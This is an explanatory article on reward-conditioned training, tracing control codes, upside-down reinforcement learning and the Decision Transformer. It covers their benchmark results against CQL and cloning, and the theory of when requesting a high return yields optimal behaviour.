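# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning of language models, from the Decision Transformer to SteerLM

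## What is reward conditioning, and what does it build on?

Reward conditioning trains a model on good and bad examples together. Each example is labelled with its reward, a numerical score for how good the output or action is. The model learns to produce outputs given that score, and users then write the score they want into the input. The idea comes from research on agents that learn from recordings of past behaviour. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) made it well known in that field with a model that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck et al., 2022) applied it to language models, and a later method, SteerLM, uses several scores at once. Most chatbot developers use a different procedure, which raises the probability of the answers people prefer. Much of the interest in reward conditioning is in whether it can replace or supplement that procedure.

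### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and a human rater scores three answers. "Buy a new shirt" gets a 0, and "Put salt on it" gets a 5. The third answer, which explains how to blot the stain, cover it with salt, rinse it in cold water and then wash the shirt, gets a 9. What can a developer teach a model with these scored answers?

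Plain imitation ignores the scores. The model learns to reproduce each answer after the question, and if it fits the data perfectly, it will give each one a third of the time. Its average score is then about 4.7, the same as the average of the records.

The developer could instead keep only the answer that scored 9 and discard the other two. The model would then give the full answer every time, and with only one question it would be hard to do better. With thousands of questions, this approach is less appealing because it discards two thirds of the data, including useful information such as the fact that salt helps.

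Reward conditioning keeps all three answers and adds each answer's score to the input. The developer trains the model on "Score: 0" and the question, followed by the advice to buy a new shirt; "Score: 5" and the question, followed by the answer about salt; and "Score: 9" and the question, followed by the full instructions. The model learns to give a different answer for each score. After training, the developer puts "Score: 9" (the requested score) in front of the question and gets the full instructions. A developer who requests a 5 gets the answer about salt.

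Requesting a 9 asks the model for the kind of answer that was labelled 9 in the training data. The score is part of the input, like any other text in the prompt. Nothing in training marks 9 as better than 0 or pushes the model towards higher scores, and training would run the same way if the rater had labelled the answers red, green and blue. No training answer was labelled 10, so the model may or may not extend the pattern sensibly when asked for one.

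### How a language model trains on text and on scores

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic skill is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In training, the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. Developers first train the model this way on enormous amounts of text, a stage they call pretraining. To write text, the model draws a token from its predictions, appends it and predicts again.

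A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and produces further questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model further to imitate given answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the answer, so the model uses the prompt as context without being trained to write it. A score can be added to that context. Some methods write it in ordinary digits or words, and others add a reward token, a special token that represents the score or score band of the output to come. All three ways of using the wine-stain answers are therefore SFT, whether on all the answers, on a filtered set, or on all the answers with the score added to the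 prompt. The filtered version is common practice and is known as rejection sampling. Developers have a model write several answers per prompt and fine-tune it on the top-scoring ones.

The scores can come from people, but people are slow, so developers often train a reward model to do the scoring. They usually show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits these scores so that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The scores still rank answers, but the scale has no fixed zero, which makes it awkward to request a particular score, such as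 9. Raters and reward models can also score one property, or attribute, at a time, such as helpfulness, toxicity or verbosity.

Preference-based training uses the same judgements to push the model towards better answers, and three algorithms will come up repeatedly.

In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a second network estimates the expected score at each token. PPO then makes tokens that did better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further, which keeps each update small.

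GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't need the second network. It draws several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If the model had just written the three wine-stain answers itself, their weights in training would be about −1.3, +0.1 and +1.2. Training would push the model away from the new-shirt answer and towards the full instructions, while the salt answer would have little effect.

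DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on recorded pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model or new answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. The three answers make three pairs, and plain DPO ignores the size of the gap in each, so a four-point win counts the same as a nine-point win.

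All of these methods train the model away from bad answers, whereas reward conditioning trains it to produce them when given a low target reward.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximise its score can produce repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or nonsense. The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, which discourages the model's output distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Lambert shows that the ideal model gives each answer its reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, if the reference model gives the three wine-stain answers equal probability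 and β is 4, the ideal model gives them probabilities of 7, 25 and 68 per cent. A smaller β shifts more probability to the answer that scored 9. The developer sets this balance once, during training, for every user, whereas a requested score can change from one question to the next.

Most reinforcement learning from human feedback still uses the penalty in 2026. Many teams that train reasoning models on checkable problems have dropped it, because a reward based on checking the answer leaves the model less to exploit.

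### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. Lambert explains its vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end. If the rewards in an episode of six readings are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the return is 3, and the return-to-go at the fourth reading is 2.

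Most of this is simpler for a chatbot. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends, so the reward equals the return. Describing agents that act over many steps requires the full vocabulary.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try actions and observe the results. It must find a good policy using only a fixed set of recorded episodes. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the recordings, whether a person, an older program or a mixture. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that collecting new data after every change of policy is prohibitively expensive in the real world, which makes the offline approach attractive. The difficulty is that improving on the recorded behaviour means acting differently from it, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the whole task as answering "what if" questions.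 For example, if nobody tried turning the heater off, the data cannot show what would have happened.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the state, without regard to reward. This is the same plain imitation as in the wine-stain example, and it has the same weakness. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a clone often cannot surpass the behaviour policy, the one that produced the recordings. A policy cloned from mediocre recordings is therefore often mediocre too.

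Cloning only the best episodes can help a great deal or hurt a great deal. Chen and colleagues tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using recordings of a half-trained agent's practice. On a scale where an expert scores 100, cloning everything scored 27.6 and cloning the top tenth scored 70.6. In the Atari game Breakout, where they used one per cent of a large archive, cloning everything scored 138.9 and cloning the top tenth scored 28.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The Breakout scores varied widely between runs, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance alone. The researchers attributed the reversal to a shortage of data. The Breakout set, at 500,000 steps, was no smaller than the Hopper set, but a policy that has to learn from screen images probably needs more steps. Discarding the worse recordings helps when enough data remains to learn the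 task, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

Value-based methods estimate the future reward of each action in each state and use those estimates to choose actions. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. This lets the methods combine good parts of different episodes into a better course of action than any recorded, which is called stitching. For example, if one episode begins well and another passes through the same state and ends well, a value-based method can learn to follow the first episode to that state and the second from there.

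The value estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data, and a method that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. To limit this, some methods forbid actions unlike the recorded ones, and others add terms to the training that constrain the values or the policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places offline methods on a line between behaviour cloning and unrestrained reinforcement learning. These methods aim to improve on the recorded behaviour while staying close enough to the data to remain grounded in it.

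Reward conditioning extends behaviour cloning. The model still predicts recorded actions from the state, but it also receives the return that the episode went on to achieve. Researchers call this family of methods return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL). These methods don't maximise a value estimate, so they don't pick actions because their value was overestimated. They do depend on return coverage, meaning how often the requested return occurs in the data.

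### Control codes

Before the Decision Transformer, language modellers had used much the same method for a different purpose, to control the topic and style of a model's writing. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code before each passage, a token that marks its source or style, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews. Labelling the passages took almost no work, because the researchers already knew where each text came from. The model is trained with the same next-token loss as an ordinary language model, but it learns p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code, instead of p(x).

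In the paper's samples, the Horror code continues the words "A knife" with a knife handle coming through a hole and a scream, while the Reviews code continues them with a satisfied customer. Web addresses also work as codes. Given a made-up CNN address about a president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. These are chosen examples, so they don't measure reliability, but they suggest that a model can respond sensibly to a code it never saw in exactly that form.

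CTRL's Reviews code comes very close to reward conditioning. In the Reviews data, the customer's star rating comes before the text, so a user can write "Rating: 5.0" to get praise for a hair product, or "Rating: 1.0" to get a complaint about a flimsy phone case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used these ratings to make CTRL write positive or negative text for a comparison. But the stars rate the product rather than the writing, so even an excellent review can have one star. Reward conditioning requires replacing the stars with a score for the text itself.

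Lu and colleagues say their method builds on control codes, the Decision Transformer's practice of stating the desired reward in advance, and the KL penalty from PPO training. Chen and colleagues had already noted that the Decision Transformer resembles text generation with control codes. They also noted that a control code usually stays fixed for a whole text, whereas the return requested of an agent decreases as it collects rewards.

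### Quality and control

Every method of this kind can be judged on quality and control. Quality is how good the answers are, usually when the user requests the highest score. Control is how closely the answers follow whatever the user requests. A model can have high quality without any control. For example, a model trained only on the best wine-stain answer scores a 9 on quality but has no control, because a user who wants the short version still gets the full instructions.

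Control can also reduce the quality of the text. Lu and colleagues report a comparison in which several methods had to continue neutral prompts in a positive tone. GPT-2, an early language model, did so half the time without any steering. CTRL, using its control codes, did so 62 per cent of the time, and GeDi, which steers a model's choice of words with a second model, 86 per cent. The comparison measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 11, CTRL 44 and GeDi 58, the reverse of their ranking on tone. The larger model belonged to the GPT-2 family, which probably favoured GPT-2 and may explain some of the gap.

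## How does the Decision Transformer turn reinforcement learning into prediction?

In 2019, before the Decision Transformer, two groups built agents that took a requested return as input. For both groups, return conditioning improved results little when the agents learned from a fixed set of recordings.

### Returns as commands

A value-based method takes a state and an action and predicts the return. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and called it upside-down reinforcement learning. His method takes the desired return and the number of steps allowed for earning it, and outputs the action. His drafts of the idea go back to December 2017.

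Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into an algorithm. Their agent receives commands such as "earn a return of 1 in the next two steps". With enough recordings, following a command is a matter of counting. Take every recorded stretch that starts in state s, lasts h steps and earns return R. The probability of action a is then

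B(a | s, R, h) = (stretches that begin with a) / (all such stretches)

Their toy example starts with two possible actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1, while a₂ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent told to earn 1 in one step takes a₂, but if it is told to earn 1 in two steps, it takes a₁ and then the only move left. In realistic tasks, few stretches of past experience match a command exactly, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the action and relied on it to generalise. After each step, the agent subtracts the reward it received from the requested return, and one from the steps remaining.

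These agents gathered their own data. They began with random episodes, kept the best ones, requested returns slightly above the average of those, and trained on the results. On a lunar-landing task, the method did about as well as DQN, a standard value-based algorithm, and worse than A2C, which combines a policy with value estimates. It beat both on a game built on Doom, but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than competing algorithms. The researchers also had difficulty getting the network to respond to the command. Results varied greatly between runs when they appended the command to the state, so they used it to multiply other signals inside the network, which strengthened its effect on the output.

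Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed almost the same method at about the same time. They argued that actions leading to a mediocre return are perfect examples of how to get a mediocre return, so no recording is a bad example once it carries the right label. They also derived the method from a familiar goal, which is to raise the return while staying close to the recorded behaviour. As with the KL penalty for language models, the ideal solution gives each episode its recorded probability times e^(Z/β), where Z is the episode's return. The extra factor depends only on the return, so the solution splits in two:

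p*(episode | Z) = p(episode | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p(Z) · e^(Z/β)

The first line is imitation of the recordings, given the return. All the improvement comes from the second line, which sets how often to request each return. In the wine-stain example with β at 4, the ideal penalised model gave the three answers 7, 25 and 68 per cent of the time. A reward-conditioned model would behave identically if its developer requested scores of 0, 5 and 9 in those proportions. Requesting a 9 every time is equivalent to removing the penalty. The equivalence is exact for a chatbot's single answer, but it can fail for an agent whose returns depend partly on luck.

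Kumar and colleagues tried two labels, the return and the advantage. The advantage is how much more an action earned than the agent could expect from that state, so computing it requires a value estimate. The advantage version did substantially better on every task. They also trained both versions on a fixed set of a million steps from a half-trained policy. The advantage version improved on the recorded behaviour, while the return version did about as well as behaviour cloning.

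### The method, step by step

Chen and colleagues went back to the plain return and changed the network. A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, processes a sequence of tokens and computes for each one a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. To use one, they wrote each episode as a sequence of returns-to-go (R̂), states (s) and actions (a):

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃, …

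The thermostat episode with rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Its sequence therefore starts with a 3, the room's temperature and the heater's action. The return-to-go comes before the action because the model can use only earlier tokens to predict it. If the sequence contained ordinary rewards instead, the model would have a record of how well the episode had gone so far, but no target for the rest of it.

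Training samples random stretches of K steps from the recordings. Each step has three tokens, one each for the return, state and action, so a stretch has 3K tokens. K was 20 for the walking robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong. The network turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, using a separate learned conversion for each type of token. The return goes in as a number rather than a word from a vocabulary. The network also adds a code for the step's position in the episode, which is the same for all three of its tokens.

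At each state token, the network predicts the action that followed. The loss is

L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | the last K returns-to-go and states, and the actions between them)

for discrete actions such as joystick moves, and the squared error for continuous ones such as the forces on a robot's joints. The states and returns are context only, like the prompt in supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried predicting them as well and saw no improvement.

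At use, the procedure is a loop:

1. The user supplies a requested return and the first state.
2. The model outputs an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the requested return and appends the result and the new state to the sequence.
4. The model outputs the next action, and so on until the episode ends.

Suppose someone requests a return of 6 from the thermostat, one point for each of six readings, and the first reading earns nothing. The request is still 6 with only five readings left, so it can no longer be met, and the loop has no way to correct it. Srivastava and colleagues had a similar problem on the lunar lander, where negative rewards raised the request, so they capped it at an estimate of the highest possible return.

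Someone also has to choose the first request. Chen and colleagues requested roughly expert-level returns from most of the robots. For Atari, they requested either about the best return in the data or about five times that. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes setting the first request above the theoretical maximum return as the general practice.

Later work has simplified the input. An earlier return-to-go is the latest one plus the rewards received in between, so it adds little to a history of states and actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go matters for choosing the action. They gave the transformer only states and actions, supplied the latest return-to-go separately, and got better scores with less computation.

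### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with route-finding. An agent moves between the nodes of a network and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so its return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. The recordings are random walks and include no expert demonstrations.

A made-up example shows how the model can produce good routes. Suppose one walk goes from A to B to C to the goal, and another goes from D to B to the goal. The return-to-go at A is −3. At B it is −2 in the first walk and −1 in the second. If the user requests −3 at A, the model moves to B, the request becomes −2, and the model repeats the first walk through C. Going straight from B to the goal would save a step, but to request that route, the user would have to know in advance that −2 was possible from A.

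In their experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the need to know this by having the model predict the return-to-go as well as the action. At B, it can now predict a return-to-go of −1, and the action paired with that return leads straight to the goal. The resulting route, from A to B to the goal, appears in neither walk. To favour short routes, they multiplied the model's probability for each path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. If the model gives six steps ten times the probability of three, the weighting makes three the favourite by 11 to 1. A length with zero probability stays at zero, so the weighting never selects an impossible length.

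The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps through a network of 20 nodes. The model's routes were nearly as short as the best possible ones. Of these routes, 15.8 per cent stitched recorded segments into new combinations, and the rest already appeared inside a recorded walk. The main experiments also lack the feature that made this work, because in them the user sets the return once and the program only subtracts from it.

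### Atari and simulated robots

The experiments mainly compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method that lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. They also compared it with cloning, which used the same network without the returns. The data for each Atari game was one per cent of a game-playing agent's recorded practice, as it was for Breakout in the earlier cloning test. Scores are averages over three training runs, and a professional player again gets 100.

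| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning everything | Cloning the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer and CQL each scored highest on two games. The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because its scores there had a standard deviation of 97.5, and it scored far below CQL on Qbert. Every method did very poorly on Seaquest.

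The robot experiments used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Each robot has three data sets: episodes from a half-trained policy, episodes recorded while training that policy, and an even mixture of half-trained and expert episodes. Over these nine data sets, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot arm called Reacher, which lowers the averages to 69.2 and 54.2. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares 74.7 with 54.2. This includes Reacher only in CQL's average and nearly doubles the Decision Transformer's lead.

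Even the lead of about 11 points is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an older version of the data sets. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, note that the newer version fixed faults in the old one and that scores on the two aren't comparable. They list the Decision Transformer's scores under the newer version, on which their own run of CQL averaged 80.6 over the nine data sets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) reports a CQL average of 77.6. CQL's scores changed most on the practice recordings. On Walker's, it scored 26.7 on the older data and 77.2 on the newer, compared with the Decision Transformer's 66.6. These results suggest that a simple prediction method came close to a leading value-based one on these robots but didn't beat it.

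### When the reward comes late

The Decision Transformer most clearly outperformed other methods on tasks where the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. In Key-to-Door, an agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key in the first room. The training recordings come from an agent acting at random, which succeeds 3.1 per cent of the time.

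After training on 10,000 of these episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and CQL 13.3 per cent. With 1,000 episodes, the figures were 71.8 and 13.1 per cent. CQL has to pass the value of reaching the door backwards, step by step, through the empty room to the key. In the Decision Transformer's data, every step of a successful episode has a return-to-go of 1, including the step where the agent picks up the key, so the model only has to learn which actions go with a 1.

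The researchers then moved the whole return in the Hopper recordings to the last step. On the mixed half-trained and expert data, CQL fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer went from 107.6 to 107.3. On the other two Hopper data sets, the Decision Transformer lost 4 to 7 points and CQL dropped to 5.2 and 2.0. With delayed rewards, there is nothing to subtract from the requested return until the end, so it stays the same throughout the episode, as it does throughout a chatbot's answer.

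Srivastava and colleagues had already seen their agents cope with delayed rewards that made standard algorithms unstable. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), the Decision Transformer outperformed CQL on nearly all of the D4RL tasks with sparse rewards, while CQL performed best when rewards were frequent. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), however, the Decision Transformer outperformed CQL on only one of three sparse-reward data sets for another simulated robot.

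### Does it only imitate the best episodes?

If the model responds to a request for a high return by copying the episodes that earned high returns, a developer could get the same result by cloning only those episodes. Chen and colleagues tested this with percentile behaviour cloning, which trains on the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data, ranked by return.

On eight robot data sets, cloning the top tenth of the data averaged 56.7. The paper reports an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, but the individual scores it lists average 54.9. Either way, the return labels brought no overall gain, and cloning the top tenth scored higher on five of the eight data sets. Emmons and colleagues found a similar result over the nine standard data sets, where their carefully tuned version of top-tenth cloning averaged 74.0 and the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. In Key-to-Door, cloning only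 the successful episodes reached 95.1 per cent, against 94.6 per cent for the Decision Transformer.

On Atari, the Decision Transformer scored more than nine times as much as top-tenth cloning on Breakout and more than forty times as much on Pong. Chen and colleagues concluded that when data is scarce, the model learns from all the episodes, including ones unlike those it is meant to produce. That is plausible, but the same scarcity makes top-tenth cloning a weak baseline. Cloning all the episodes is a stronger one, and it differs from the Decision Transformer only in lacking the returns. The Decision Transformer beat it by about 129 points on Breakout and 21 on Pong. There was no clear difference on Seaquest, or on Qbert, where plain cloning was slightly ahead. The Decision Transformer led every form of cloning by a wide margin only on Breakout.

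With the Decision Transformer, the developer doesn't have to choose a cutoff, which nobody can do well without trying the policies out. But the developer still has to choose the first return to request. Emmons and colleagues tuned theirs for every task, and they call choosing it without trials an open problem.

When the recorded behaviour is already good, these choices matter little. Rawat simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock and used recordings of a sensible pricing rule. Plain cloning earned 96.8 per cent of the best possible return, and the Decision Transformer earned 96.3 per cent.

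### Is the transformer necessary?

Chen and colleagues found that their model played Atari games much worse without its history. When they cut the context to a single step, the Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. This is surprising because each state already included several recent screen images, which are usually enough to choose a move. The researchers suggest that the history helps the model identify which policy it is imitating. The training recordings come from an agent that was improving as it practised, so the same screen can precede a beginner's move or a skilled one.

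Emmons and colleagues averaged 71.7 on the nine robot data sets with a much simpler network, three points below the Decision Transformer. The network had two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps, and its input was the current state and the average reward per remaining step. They used the name RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, for all methods that filter, weight or condition recorded behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents both filtering by return and conditioning on return under this heading.

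They found that two things mattered more than the architecture, one of which was the network's capacity. A conditional policy has to represent both good and poor behaviour, so it needs a larger network than a policy with one way of acting. This may explain why the 2019 versions performed poorly. Larger networks can also memorise small data sets. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent this, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The prediction loss is a poor guide for choosing the network size and dropout. On a set of kitchen tasks, networks with almost identical losses on unseen data differed in their returns by a factor of up to 1.4.

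The other was what to condition on. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to complete several chores, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch. The network averaged 1.0 out of 100 when asked for a high reward and 54.0 when given the desired final state of the kitchen. In a set of mazes, it averaged 25.6 with rewards and 53.5 with the location of the goal, while the Decision Transformer scored 19.8. Emmons and colleagues suspect that a location helps the network to generalise across space. A target reward doesn't indicate where to go. The comparison somewhat favours goals, because setting one requires the developer to know what the reward is for and not merely observe it.

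### Planning instead of requesting

Janner and colleagues developed the Trajectory Transformer at the same time as the Decision Transformer. Their model also treats episodes as sequences, but it predicts all the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in them. It divides each quantity into 100 bins, so every number becomes a token. Each step takes N + M + 2 tokens for a state with N numbers and an action with M numbers, compared with three in the Decision Transformer.

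This model uses its predictions to plan, rather than being given a return to aim for. It plans with beam search, a technique from language generation. The program extends a set of possible futures step by step, and after each step it keeps those with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted return-to-go. In the main experiments it kept up to 256 futures and looked 15 steps ahead. The agent takes the first action of the best future and plans again from the new state. Because the model samples actions that are likely in the recordings, the search is less likely to choose an untried action whose return the model overestimates.

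With planning, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine robot data sets, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. The difference was far larger in mazes where the only reward is for reaching the goal and few recordings show a complete route. There the predicted returns were too uninformative to guide the search, so Janner and colleagues replaced them with estimates from implicit Q-learning, a value-based method. The combination averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for implicit Q-learning alone and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer, which had almost no complete routes to imitate. However, planning with a long context could take several seconds per action, too slow to control most robots in real time.

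## When does asking for a high return produce the best behaviour?

The Decision Transformer learned to solve Key-to-Door from random play but did poorly in the mazes. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analysed a return-conditioned model with unlimited data and no prediction errors. They found that it behaves optimally if the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome, the recordings contain the requested return, and someone knows the best return to request.

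### What a request computes

Suppose the behaviour policy β takes action a in state s with probability β(a | s), and the recordings show which return R followed each time. By Bayes' rule, a perfect model that receives the state and a requested return chooses its action with probability

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here P(R | s, a) is how often action a led to the return R from state s, and P(R | s) is how often the recordings reached R from s after any action. The model therefore reweights the recorded behaviour. An action's probability doubles if it led to R twice as often as average, and falls to zero if it never led to R.

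The formula weights each action by how often it led to a return of exactly R. It ignores the action's other returns, and therefore its average return. It also weights each action by how often the behaviour policy took it, so a rarely taken action becomes likely only if it led to R a much larger share of the time than the alternatives did.

### High returns from bad actions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem using a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a return of 0.9. The risky one gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average return is 0.1. In 1,000 recordings, half of each action, about 50 would have a return of 1, all from the risky action. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the risky action every time and gets 0.1 on average. More recordings would not help, because only the risky action can return 1. Rawat describes this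 as choosing actions for the upper tail of their returns instead of the average.

A request for 0.9 solves this example, since only the safe action ever earned 0.9. In a second example, no request works. The only possible returns are 0 and 1. The good action has a 90 per cent chance of earning 1, but the behaviour policy took it only 10 per cent of the time. The bad action has a 10 per cent chance of earning 1, and the behaviour policy took it the other 90 per cent of the time. Each action therefore earned a 1 in 9 per cent of all recordings, so a model asked for 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, compared with 0.18 in the recordings and 0.9 for always taking the good action.

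Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same weakness in trained models. One of their tests was a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles and new tiles appear at random. The agent won by making a 128 tile, and the training data mixed random and expert play. The Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of its games at its best setting, while CQL won 70 per cent. Using all five million steps of data instead of 5 per cent of them did not improve the return-conditioned model. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual robot and Atari benchmarks are nearly deterministic, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method can handle randomness.

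### A guarantee and its conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earn the requested return.
- **Near-determinism:** each action in each state has one expected reward and one expected next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state itself can be random.
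- **Consistent requests:** after each step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

With no randomness, ε is zero and the model earns exactly the return the user requests, provided the recordings contain it. Requesting the best possible return then produces the best possible behaviour. With some randomness, a surprise can happen at any of the H steps and can remove up to the whole return of H, which gives the H² term. The 1/α term appears because luck may account for a larger share of the episodes that achieve the requested return when that return is rare.

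For example, suppose episodes last ten steps and one action in 10,000 has an unexpected result. If a tenth of the recordings earned the requested return, the model falls short by at most 0.12 points out of a possible 10. If only one recording in 1,000 earned it, the bound is just over 10 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, but the researchers use the gambles to show that no proof could tighten it by more than a constant factor.

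The theorem also does not show how to find the right request. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that receive two requests, one for the return and one for the total safety cost, such as the number of collisions. It extended the theorem to such pairs and to returns that vary continuously. In the paper's experiments, trained agents often missed the requested cost. Some exceeded it, some were far too cautious, and some did both at different settings.

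Their analysis suggests a remedy. When the environment is nearly deterministic and some further conditions hold, the gap between request and result is mostly a smooth function of the request, and it shrinks as the number of recordings grows. Trying one request therefore gives information about similar ones. Their method starts with requests expected to be safe and searches outward for a better one, keeping within the cost limit with high probability. However, the agent has to run in the real environment during the search, which offline reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

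### When good episodes are too rare

Return coverage can fail badly even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where an agent first picks one of two branches. Each good move earns one point in the better branch and half a point in the worse one, and a bad move ends the scoring. The behaviour policy picks each branch half the time, then makes good moves 10% of the time in the better branch and 50% of the time in the worse one.

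Earning three points in the better branch takes three good moves in a row, which happened once in 1,000 attempts. In the worse branch it takes six good moves in a row, which happened once in 64 attempts. A request for 3 therefore sends the agent down the worse branch about 94 per cent of the time. Only a return of more than half a point per step identifies the better branch, because the worse branch cannot produce it. In 20-step episodes, fewer than one recording in ten billion earned that much, and every two extra steps make such a recording ten times rarer.

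A value-based method avoids this because it learns from single moves. It needs enough examples of each move to learn that good moves in the better branch earn more. It can then calculate the value of a long run of good moves, even if no such run appears in the training data.

The researchers saw a similar effect with trained networks. In their simulation, a point moving around a plane earns 1 for every step it spends in a goal region. The recordings were random walks. In one version, the point also lost 1 for every step in a ring around the goal, so most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they earned inside it. Neither the Decision Transformer nor the simpler RvS network achieved a positive return. When the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, both did well, although implicit Q-learning (IQL) still did better.

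### Why stitching fails

A return covers a whole episode or the remainder of one, which makes it hard to combine parts of different episodes. Suppose half of the episodes that start at A go to a junction, turn left and earn nothing, and the other half go elsewhere and also earn nothing. Other episodes start at B, go to the same junction, turn right and earn 1. The best plan from A is to go to the junction and turn right.

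No episode from A earned a 1, so the model has no examples of a request for 1 at A. A request for 0 leads to the junction half the time, but the request is still 0 when the model gets there, so it turns left. A value-based method avoids this problem because it learns that the junction is worth 1, and then that the move from A to the junction is also worth 1.

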